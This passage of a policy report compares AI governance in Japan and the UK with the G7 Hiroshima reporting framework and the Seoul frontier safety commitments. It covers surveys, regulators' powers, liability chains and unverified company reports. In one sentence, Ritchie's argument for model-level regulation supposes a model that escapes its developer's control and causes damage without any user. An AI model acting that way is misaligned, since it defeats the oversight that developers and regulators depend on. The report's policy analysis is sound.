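These figures probably make the guidelines look more influential than they are. The ministry recruited respondents through industry associations, and companies that care about AI governance may have been more likely to reply. In 2025 it added two associations to the original three, one of them devoted to AI governance. The six-point rise in use could easily be due to chance in samples this small, and the larger rise in company-wide sharing may be partly due to the new respondents.

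Still, some companies do use the guidelines. The most common uses in 2025 included writing or updating internal rules, sharing the guidelines as a reference and identifying the most important risks. One company reported revising its checklist and governance arrangements every time a new version came out. This is roughly what the ministries hoped for, but it doesn't show whether products became safer.

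Other companies doubted that following the guidelines was worthwhile. One respondent in 2024, mainly a provider, suspected that many businesses gave them little weight because they had no legal force, and worried that complying might put it at a disadvantage. Another complained that the guidelines made pilot projects more expensive without helping either the company or its customer. Such companies face almost no penalty for a breach.

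The surveys contain very little information about frontier developers. Only ten respondents in 2025 classed themselves as developers of any kind, and the published results do not name them. Respondents most often gave priority to security, false information and privacy, which matter to almost any business using AI.

Neither survey contains evidence that the guidelines led OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to change a test, delay a release or add a safeguard, and nor do the ministries' case studies. For version 1.2, the ministries updated five case studies, all on Japanese groups such as NEC and SoftBank, and added ones on IBM and Amazon Web Services. The new case studies describe IBM's ethics board and Amazon's certification under an international standard. Both are real governance measures, but neither is specific to Japan, and describing them cannot show that the guidelines caused them.

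The AI Strategy Team had suggested strengthening the guidelines by asking companies to comply in return for government help with data and model development. That might work on a Japanese start-up, but it would give the state little influence over a foreign developer that does not need the help.

### How the guidelines learn

If agile governance works, each version should improve on the last because the ministries have learned what went wrong. The pace of updates so far is respectable. In July 2025 a METI official put it at one or two a year, with no fixed schedule. For version 1.2, the communications ministry's secretariat collected opinions in the second half of October 2025 and had a list of issues by 2 December. The new version came out on 31 March 2026, less than six months after the first opinions came in.

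By comparison, the AI Promotion Act took about ten months from the study group's first meeting to passage by the Diet. The guidelines took somewhat less time.

According to the secretariat's account of the year's work, each ministry ran its own expert committee on the revision, Japan AISI and the consultancy PwC provided support, and a senior council approved the result. The revision drew on committee members' opinions, the business survey and research into trends in AI governance.

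This process worked well for addressing complaints about the guidelines. In the 2024 survey, companies said the document was too long and abstract, and that they could not always tell whether they counted as users or providers. For version 1.2, the ministries clarified the roles and prepared a beginner's guide and a chatbot to help people find the relevant passages.

The experts' advice on safety is harder to trace in the text. On 5 March 2026, at the METI committee's last meeting before publication, members asked for a way to confirm that an AI model is authentic. A week later, the ministries' list of changes included advice that developers check models' authenticity. Members also thought the security principle was too general and wanted it to mention concrete measures such as sandboxing (running an AI system in a closed environment where it can do little damage). The overview of the finished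 version keeps the general wording.

A more serious weakness is that the ministries don't measure whether the guidelines reduce harm. They know how many respondents have heard of the document and how many have used it, but not whether companies that follow it have fewer accidents than companies that ignore it. In METI's terms, they have looked at changing conditions and added new risks, but they have skipped most of step 5. They also haven't revised the top-level goals, since the ten principles in version 1.2 are the same as in version 1.0.

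In papers for its expert committee, the communications ministry acknowledged that the latest revision's treatment of agents is basic and was added to older text rather than worked out systematically. The two ministries therefore set up a working group in August 2026 to revise the appendix's ten pages on risks.

Hiroshi Nakagawa, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the nine-member group. It includes people from SoftBank, Rakuten, an insurer and a robotics company, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, for a little over four hours in total, and moved from a draft list of risks to a policy for classifying them.

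Outsiders cannot follow the working group's reasoning. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) that the secretariat had not published its explanatory papers for any of the three meetings. The published minutes record that members held a discussion but not what anyone said. The group's rules require openness by default and allow exceptions, for example to protect someone's interests, but the web page with the minutes gives no reason for making an exception. The ministries also did not publish the paper on the group's work that went to the communications ministry's committee on 30 October.

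Members from competing companies might speak more freely about their own failures in private, and the final list will be public. But METI's model relies on outsiders to judge how well governance is working. Without the papers or a record of the discussion, they cannot tell whether the group added a risk because of an accident, a test result or one member's hunch. They also cannot tell which risks it considered and rejected.

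The ministries plan to publish the next version in late March 2027. Their draft measures include giving agents the fewest permissions possible and stopping them when they behave abnormally, with separate instructions for developers, providers and users.

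## The UK's five principles and its sector regulators

Japan's ministries wrote their guidelines for companies, while the British government addressed its 2023 principles to sector regulators, which already enforce the law in fields such as finance, medicines and communications. It asked these regulators to apply the principles using their existing powers.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed five principles in its white paper of March 2023. It kept them all after a 12-week consultation, in a response with the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (DSIT, 2024):

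1. **Safety, security and robustness.** An AI system should work reliably and withstand attack.
2. **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, within reason, how the system reaches its results.
3. **Fairness.** The system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
4. **Accountability and governance.** Somebody identifiable should be answerable for it.
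5. **Contestability and redress.** A person whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Regulators cannot fine a company for breaching one of these principles. They can only enforce existing law, such as the Equality Act or data protection law, and DSIT wanted the principles to guide how they did so. Regulators have no legal duty to follow the principles. Many respondents to the consultation saw advantages in such a duty, but DSIT preferred to stay flexible and said it would keep the question under review.

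Ministers ask a regulator to consider the principles, and the regulator may then issue guidance. A company that ignores the guidance risks a penalty only if it also breaks an existing law. Frontier developers could support this arrangement while giving up almost nothing, and the foreword to DSIT's response names Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters.

DSIT accepted that regulators working alone would leave gaps and duplicate each other's work. It therefore began setting up a "central function", a team inside the department that would monitor risks across the economy, review regulators' powers, help regulators coordinate and measure whether the system worked. It also announced £10 million for regulators to build their AI skills and tools. That would be less than £800,000 each if split equally among the 13 regulators DSIT had written to about their AI plans.

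### From the loan applicant back to the developer

DSIT used a fictional case to show who is liable when AI causes harm. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model (a large model that others can adapt for many purposes). Because of biased training data, the tool rejects a well-suited candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The last company in the chain, here the accountancy firm, is commonly liable, and in limited circumstances the software company may be too. DSIT admitted that it is difficult to hold anyone but the company using the tool liable under equality law.

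A bank would be in much the same position. Suppose a British bank buys a loan-assessment tool that a British software company built on an American frontier model. The tool turns down black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. (This example is invented.)

| Regulator | What it could examine | Whom it could most easily act against |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | How the bank treats its customers | The bank |
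| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Whether the bank discriminated in providing a service | The bank |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | How each company handled personal data | Mainly the bank, and the others where they processed personal data |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Whether anyone broke consumer or competition law | Whichever company broke it |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Nothing, because lending is outside its field | Nobody |

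The bank can't avoid responsibility by blaming the model. It could add a human check or stop using the tool, but it can't retrain the American model and may know very little about the training data. DSIT recognised that organisations using a general-purpose model may be badly placed to find or reduce its risks.

The ICO and the CMA can regulate further up the AI supply chain. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, said at a hearing on 4 February 2026 that its remit covered personal data everywhere from the training of a model to an app on someone's phone (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Applying the law to a model is harder. For example, a person may have the right to have their data deleted, but it cannot be deleted from a trained model, so the ICO has to decide which filters or blocks would be good enough. Malcolm accepted that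 there were "open questions around foundation models".

A frontier developer is therefore subject to British law, but each regulator oversees only the conduct within its own field. If the same American model could also tell a criminal how to break into the bank's payment system, none of the five regulators in the table would have a clear power to make the developer fix that. DSIT wrote in 2024 that developers of the most capable general-purpose models had "the least clear legal responsibilities", even though their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

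A developer may also avoid liability under UK copyright law if it copies the training material abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. Narayan, the AI minister, said at the 2026 Labour conference that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the position, since a developer that copies unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but probably not prosecution.

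### More guidance than enforcement

DSIT asked the 13 regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Each was asked to describe the risks in its field, the steps it was taking, whether it had the right skills, and its plans for the next year. This was only a request, so a regulator could give as little detail as it chose.

Some regulators were already working on AI. The CMA had reviewed foundation models for their effects on competition and consumers, and the ICO had updated its guidance on AI and fairness. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had been working on AI in medical devices since 2021. It has unusually strong powers, because it can require a manufacturer to take an unsafe device off the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution.

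By 2026 the regulators' record was uneven. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *AI regulation in the UK*, judged the CMA particularly active. It found that the ICO, FCA and Ofcom had issued guidance and discussed good practice but avoided enforcement, while other regulators had been slower and had less money and expertise. Ofcom has since investigated the social media platform X over its AI chatbot, Grok, which makes it at least a partial exception.

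The regulators' resources differ widely. At the February hearing Ofcom said it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC, which enforces equality law across the British economy, had had the same budget of £17.1 million a year since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. The government had said in early 2025 that it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

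She explained that powers are less of a problem for the EHRC than capacity. If a system seems to discriminate, the commission can examine the data behind it. It also supported the case of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which performed worse on black faces, did not recognise him. He could not have afforded the case on his own, so for him the fifth principle, contestability and redress, depended on help from a body whose budget had been frozen for more than a decade.

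This case also concerned the use of AI at work, after the harm had happened. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the committee that its powers over AI were "really at the deployment and use-case level". Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, and asked whether any of the regulators present could refuse a new AI product. The EHRC and the ICO both said no. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

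Three weeks later Narayan confirmed to the committee that most British regulators check compliance after release (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He gave one clear exception, which is that organisations must meet legal conditions before they let a system make certain decisions about people automatically. He also said developers would face specific criminal liability over models' ability to create child sexual abuse material. Few other parts of British law single out developers.

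New legislation will let the ICO compel witnesses and order a company to pay for a technical report by an outside expert. Malcolm said such reports would help it look "under the hood" at how companies build and test their models. These powers could be valuable in the bank case, because the ICO could ask how the companies tested for bias. They would be much less useful for the break-in, which might not involve personal data.

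### The missing centre

Under DSIT's design, somebody had to notice what individual regulators missed. In 2024 the department promised to work with regulators and other ministries to find gaps in their powers. A Commons committee had asked for such an analysis the year before.

In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether anyone had finished a study of the regulatory gaps across AI. He said he had not seen one, and that his department had instead looked at particular areas of harm, such as online safety. Some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act because they neither connected users with each other nor searched the live internet, and ministers had asked Parliament for powers to close that gap. He did not know whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps themselves.

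Finding gaps one harm at a time lets officials start from things that have hurt people and act without waiting for a survey of the whole economy. But it works badly for harms that have not happened yet, which include most of the severe risks people associate with frontier models.

Coordination has also remained partial. The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which dates from 2020, before the white paper. Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) describes the forum as voluntary. The EHRC does not belong to it, though it worked with the forum's four members on a project about fairness in AI. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that many regulators were responsible for some AI harms but no single body coordinated them. This is a serious failure on the system's own terms,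 because it was supposed to have a central function.

The government abolished DSIT in 2026. By November there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with a Commons committee to scrutinise it. The change has had no obvious effect on the regulators so far, which is unsurprising because their powers come from their own statutes. The central function is more exposed because it was a team inside DSIT with no statute of its own, and its role in the new department is unclear. AI gained more senior representation in government that year, as Narayan rose from the most junior rank of ministers in February to attending the Cabinet by the autumn.

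The government's answer to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. According to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), it had not appeared on 1 December.

### Who answers for the model

Ministers have defended the system as a division of labour. UK AISI, the government's testing institute, examines frontier models before release if the developer agrees. Regulators enforce the law once companies and public bodies use the models. Narayan called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

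In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, argued that the UK's testing institute has excellent technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation, and that its findings do not lead to regulatory action. The government may therefore identify a risk without being able to prevent it. The report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), recommended a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it found harm.

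Narayan said the testing institute often talks to Ofcom, and that Ofcom can use what it learns. But better communication would not let Ofcom act outside its own sectors. If the institute warned Ofcom that a model was good at breaking into hospital computers, Ofcom could not order the developer to delay the release.

Oli Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, makes the broader case for regulating models in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, addressed to the government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026. One of his arguments is that regulating models is more efficient. The government could ask a few developers once to make their models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), instead of asking thousands of companies that use those models but lack the expertise and access to do much about jailbreaks. He compares this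 with road safety law, which covers both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

He also argues that some harms have no responsible user to regulate. A criminal who uses a model to attack a bank will not follow the FCA's guidance, and a model that escapes its developer's control might do damage without any user. In both cases the developer is the only company that could have prevented the harm by changing the model.

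Defenders of the sector approach argue that harm usually depends on how people use AI, and that sector regulators understand those uses best. Stating the government's position, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors" (quoted in Ritchie). In a Lords debate in June 2026, reported by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker from the party that set up the testing institute also opposed a single AI regulator, and wanted existing regulators to weigh the principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

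Good evidence supports this view. Stephenson told the human rights committee about a government attempt to find people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. In 63% of the cases it identified, the person had not permanently left. Some may have flown out and returned over the Irish land border, where the data did not record them. A safer model would not have fixed those records. She also said London's police had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. The police decided where to put the cameras, and no duty on the software's developer would have changed that decision.

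These examples support keeping sector regulators, and Ritchie agrees that the approach works well for many everyday uses, but they don't show that sector regulators are enough. The bank in the earlier example can test its loan decisions for bias, and the FCA and EHRC know what to ask. Neither the bank nor its regulators can do the same for the abilities the model gives people outside the bank. DSIT drew this distinction in 2024. It preferred to regulate use for the large majority of AI systems but made the case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable ones. It said it was holding off on those requirements because it did not yet understand the risks well enough.

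A new regulator might make developers less willing to show their models to the testing institute, for fear the results would be used against them. To address this, Ritchie suggests keeping the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they share. That would protect developers' candour, but it might also recreate some of the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants to close. The regulator could not act on findings it never received, so it would need its own power to demand tests.

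Two parliamentary committees have since sided with the critics. The human rights committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's testers and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

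### Binding the bank and asking the developer

Japan also relies on laws that predate AI to address most AI harms. In both countries, a company that uses AI to serve customers faces more binding rules than the company that trained the model.

Britain's five principles give developers no list of what they should do comparable to the one in Japan's guidelines. But a British regulator that finds a breach in its own field can often punish it. Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the state look into harm in any field, but gives officials no power to punish breaches.

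Rules that bind the bank could still constrain the developer indirectly. A bank that may have to pay for a biased loan tool has good reason to demand test results from its suppliers and ask them to share the cost if the model is at fault. This might work quite well if there were many equally good models, but a few large companies make the best ones, and a bank that wants one has to accept much of what the developer offers. The human rights committee found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

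## The Hiroshima Process: reporting in public without verification

A bank that wants to know how OpenAI and Anthropic test their models can read the companies' answers to a standard questionnaire on the OECD's website. The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched as G7 host in 2023. Companies volunteer to fill it in, and the OECD publishes their answers without checking whether they are true.

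### From principles to a questionnaire

The G7's digital ministers adopted the guiding principles and the code of conduct in December 2023. Yoshinaga counts eleven principles, while *The Gender Code* (2025), a paper on gender in international AI policy, gives twelve. The numbers differ because the G7 wrote one list of eleven for developers and another of twelve for everyone who builds or uses AI. The code restates the eleven principles for developers as eleven more detailed actions.

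Four of these actions matter most for frontier models. Developers should assess and reduce a model's risks before releasing it, share information about incidents, and publish what the model can do and where it fails. They should also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run it. The other actions cover areas such as labelling AI-generated content, technical standards and personal data.

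Like Japan's own guidelines, the code has no pass mark for any of this, and a developer judges for itself which risks are acceptable.

In March 2024 the ministers promised, in the Trento Declaration, to develop ways of monitoring the code, and the G7 then gave the job to the OECD. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), a summary by the G7's Italian presidency, limits the monitoring to organisations "choosing to implement" the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

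Thirteen companies had promised to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen reported, though the OECD did not publish Amazon's answers until 31 October, more than six months after the first deadline.

### One reporting cycle

An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or any other country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It doesn't have to build models.

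The first Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The first four covered identifying risks; managing them and keeping systems secure; publishing information about AI systems; and governing the organisation and its response to incidents. The last three covered marking AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. Most questions were open-ended, and there was no page limit. A company could write about one model or the whole business.

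The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. It replaced many open questions with tick-boxes and asked each organisation whether it develops models, builds applications or uses other people's systems. It also added questions about AI agents, such as whether a person can interrupt one. The table shows how version 2.0 covers the four actions above.

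| Action in the code | What the OECD now asks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | When a severe risk counts as "unreasonable", who decides on release, and on what evidence | Free text |
| Share information about incidents | Whether the organisation receives and shares reports, with whom, and how it acts on them | Tick-boxes and free text |
| Protect model weights | Whether it restricts and logs access to them, and how it guards against insiders | Tick-boxes, then a short description |
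| Disclose capabilities | Whether its public documents cover abilities, limits and test results | Tick-boxes and links |

Some of these questions are much better than the old ones. In 2025, "unreasonable risks" appeared only as an example in a general question about classifying risk. Severe risks now have their own question, with the capability thresholds in the Seoul commitments as one model for an answer. A reader of a full reply to the question about release would learn who at the company can stop a launch.

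But companies can still leave out a lot. A company without formal thresholds may describe how it makes decisions instead, and examples of intolerable risks are optional. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, concludes that a company could submit a report without naming any risks it faces or saying how it reduces them.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each reporting organisation to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may privately ask for further information, but they don't assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full. On the page listing the reports, it warns that it does not "review, screen, verify,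 or redact" them.

Under the pilot rules, an organisation has to report at least every 12 months. If it misses a year, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report, the heaviest penalty the OECD may impose is removal from a web page that displays participants' names and logos. Since OECD staff don't verify the answers, an outsider would probably have to find the contradiction first. Even the yearly duty isn't firm, since at the launch of version 2.0 the OECD (2026) only invited organisations to update their reports annually.

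### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Twenty-five of the reports were from the first round in 2025, and 35 had come out since 2 October 2026. Sixteen of the 25 first-round participants reported again. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, went from no reports to ten. Japan had eight in the new round and the United States had seven.

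Most of these organisations are nowhere near the frontier of AI. They include a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. This is partly deliberate, because the OECD (2026) designed version 2.0 with small and medium-sized companies in mind. The total is therefore a poor guide to how well the process covers the riskiest models. A list of large AI companies is more useful:

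| Company | 2025 round | 2026 round, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Cohere | Absent | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Absent, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | Absent | Absent, despite a pledge |
| Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Absent | Absent |

The process covers the three best-known frontier developers, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme. The OECD's table lists no organisation under the United Kingdom or China, though Google's entry presumably covers Google DeepMind. The eligibility rule appears to exclude Chinese developers, although they make the best models that anyone can download.

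Pledges have not reliably predicted who reports. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use it. Six months later, 20 of them had a report in the new round. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which both develop models in Japan, were among those that had pledged but not yet reported. Anthropic was not on the list but did report. The missing organisations can still submit, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. However, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a cut-off of 1 September for its next analysis, which they have missed.

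Anyone can see that Meta is missing from the table. The rules do not require Meta to explain its absence, and they impose no penalty for it.

### What the companies wrote

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed the first 20 reports and was published by the OECD in September 2025. Larger technology companies described more advanced ways of evaluating risk than smaller ones did. Companies with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Few participants had made much progress on technical methods of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and only a small number were looking into security problems related to artificial general intelligence.

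The OECD could only summarise what companies had written about themselves. There is slightly better evidence that reporting itself had some effect. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. These benefits might lead a company to report even if no outsider read the result, but they do not show that its models are safer.

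Bogen and colleagues, mostly from two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved.

They found the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as companies deploying AI. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents.

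The answers were also hard to check. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described attacking their own models to find weaknesses but rarely gave error rates or scores that would show how well this worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questionnaire, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how it did X.

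They also noticed that some developers of the largest models gave less specific information than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had written for other purposes, even though developers of such models face the most scrutiny and have the most resources to answer in detail.

About half the people surveyed had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The researchers sought out some people who were less familiar with it, so the sample doesn't represent the field. Still, a report can affect a company's reputation only if someone reads it, and even among specialists the readership may be small.

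The Hiroshima Process may not have caused the practices that companies described. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), a commentary on the OECD's analysis, notes a trend of companies stressing EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company's Hiroshima report could therefore truthfully describe good practice that is mostly due to that legislation.

### Two answers to the same question

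In the first round, the OECD asked every organisation how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has five paragraphs on the subject. OpenAI wrote that both people and automated systems attack its models before release. It said that before launching GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. It also named two independent laboratories, Apollo and METR, and the British and American government institutes as testers.

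The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence directing the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than refer readers to its other pages or documents.

Anthropic's website may well contain more detail than OpenAI's five paragraphs, so Anthropic did not necessarily disclose less overall. But the G7 wanted comparable answers, and readers have to assemble Anthropic's from several web pages. Anthropic can also edit those pages, so someone who follows the links in 2027 may not find what the company said in 2025.

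Some of the companies' claims are easier to test than others:

| Claim | Who could check it | Earlier source the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before launch | The testers | GPT-4o system card (its published account of the model's abilities and tests) |
| OpenAI: Apollo and METR tested its o1 model | The two laboratories | o1 system card |
| OpenAI: a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release | Outsiders, but only in part, since OpenAI judges what is sufficient | Its safety framework |
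| Anthropic: it publishes a system card or addendum with each model release | Anyone | The cards themselves |
| Anthropic: all staff learn about its safety framework when they join | Its staff | None |
| OpenAI: it restricts and logs access when it tests certain unreleased models | Its staff, or an auditor it let in | None |
| OpenAI: its testing is "rigorous" | Nobody, without an agreed standard | None |

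Outsiders could check most of the claims that were already public, but only insiders could confirm most of the new ones. A reader who knew both companies' system cards and safety frameworks would have learned a few things about staff training and internal procedures. In their answers on risk and testing, neither company reported a new test result, a previously undisclosed incident, or a model it had held back.

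One of Anthropic's answers, unlike the vaguer ones, can be checked. The OECD listed several kinds of information, including the results of safety evaluations and of attempts to break the model's safeguards, and asked which of them the company's public documents contained. Anthropic replied that they contained all of them. Readers can compare that claim with the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's newest model at the time.

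### Is an unchecked report worth having?

The best argument for the process is that countries with very different laws agreed on it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, propose the code of conduct as a common framework across legal systems. Yoshinaga thinks binding global rules are unlikely while countries differ so much in legal tradition and institutional capacity, and that shared principles are a more practical way to bring countries closer together. By October 2025, 58 countries and regions had joined a group that supports the process.

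The EU, the United States and Japan could all accept the code because it does not commit any of them to a particular view of regulation. This also means that a developer that follows it in Japan has no guarantee of satisfying an EU regulator, as the OECD tells participants.

The reports also give outsiders statements to quote. If a former employee revealed that a company had never run the tests it described, the company would have to explain a statement it had attested to. Specific statements therefore raise *p*, the chance that someone notices a breach. Repeated reports should help too, because readers will be able to see whether a company has quietly dropped a practice. Version 2.0 also has an optional question about the staff time and money that compliance takes. Honest answers would give outsiders some figures for *c*, the cost of complying, which they usually have to guess.

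Critics first point to self-selection, which affects every voluntary scheme. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had reported. These organisations knew the questionnaire well, so those that didn't complete it probably saw little benefit in doing so.

Participants have also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, which would make reputation matter more, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their concern about honesty is reasonable, because nobody verifies the reports and a company that admitted its security was weak would score below one that kept quiet. But without a ranking or verification, a careful developer gains little over a careless one that writes a good report.

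The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make answers easier to compare but no more credible. Two hypothetical developers could both tick the box for independent third-party testing, even if one gave a laboratory full access for three months and the other paid a consultant for an afternoon.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies should state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. They also want governments and large customers to consider the reports when they award contracts or funding. This second idea would address missing reports as well as vague ones, since a company that had not reported might lose business.

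### Anthropic's proposal for Japan

On 11 November 2026 Anthropic's Japanese arm went further, telling the Cabinet Office working group on the AI Promotion Act that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for frontier developers. The legal duties it considered suitable included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It wanted countries to accept a single model evaluation and a single report, and proposed that a Hiroshima report count towards a legal reporting duty in Japan.

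This would spare developers some duplicate paperwork, which the working group also wants to avoid. It might also improve participation, because if Japanese law required Meta or xAI to report anyway, they would have a reason to do it through the OECD, where everyone could read their reports.

The working group's outline of what a revised law should contain, circulated a week later, calls for reports after serious harm and when the government demands them. An annual questionnaire suits neither, because it would come far too late after an incident and the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential information, which an investigator would often need. A Hiroshima report would fit better with the regular risk reports that Anthropic suggested, though a developer would have to update it twice as often.

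Much would depend on what Japanese officials could do with the report. If they had to accept any report published by the OECD, a developer could meet a legal duty with a page of links to its own website. If they could ask for the evidence behind an answer and penalise a false one, developers would have to answer much more carefully.

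## The Seoul commitments: what companies promised and what they did

The Hiroshima code lets each developer judge which risks are acceptable. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to state in advance which risks they considered acceptable. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. None was Japanese, and London-based Google DeepMind took part only through Google.

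### The promises and their qualifying words

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. To take an invented example of roughly how they would work, suppose a developer decides that it could not tolerate a model that lets a biology student make a dangerous virus. It publishes that threshold in its safety framework, then tests its next model and finds that it crosses the threshold. The developer adds filters and tests again. If the filters keep the model below the threshold, it may release the model. If nothing works, it has promised not to release the model and to stop developing it.

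Most of these promises come with qualifications:

| Promise | Qualification | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks across a model's life cycle | Before and during training only "as appropriate", though always before release | Whatever tests the company publishes |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Applies to risks "unless adequately mitigated" | The thresholds, but rarely whether a model has crossed one |
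| Publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France | None | Whether it exists |
| Not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | "In the extreme", and the company judges the remaining risk | Very little, unless the company announces it |
| Be open about how it carries all this out | Except where openness would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information | Whatever the company chooses to disclose |

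The text names nobody to monitor compliance. One note says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but not who should do so. Companies should share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", "as appropriate", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States, so the British government, which co-hosted the summit, gained no specific right to information from any of them.

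The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why, and this right mattered a great deal in 2026.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the British government's technology department, asked whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

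### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. The framework was due before the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, the British government added more companies to the list, including the Chinese developer MiniMax, MLex (2025) reported. That brought the total to twenty.

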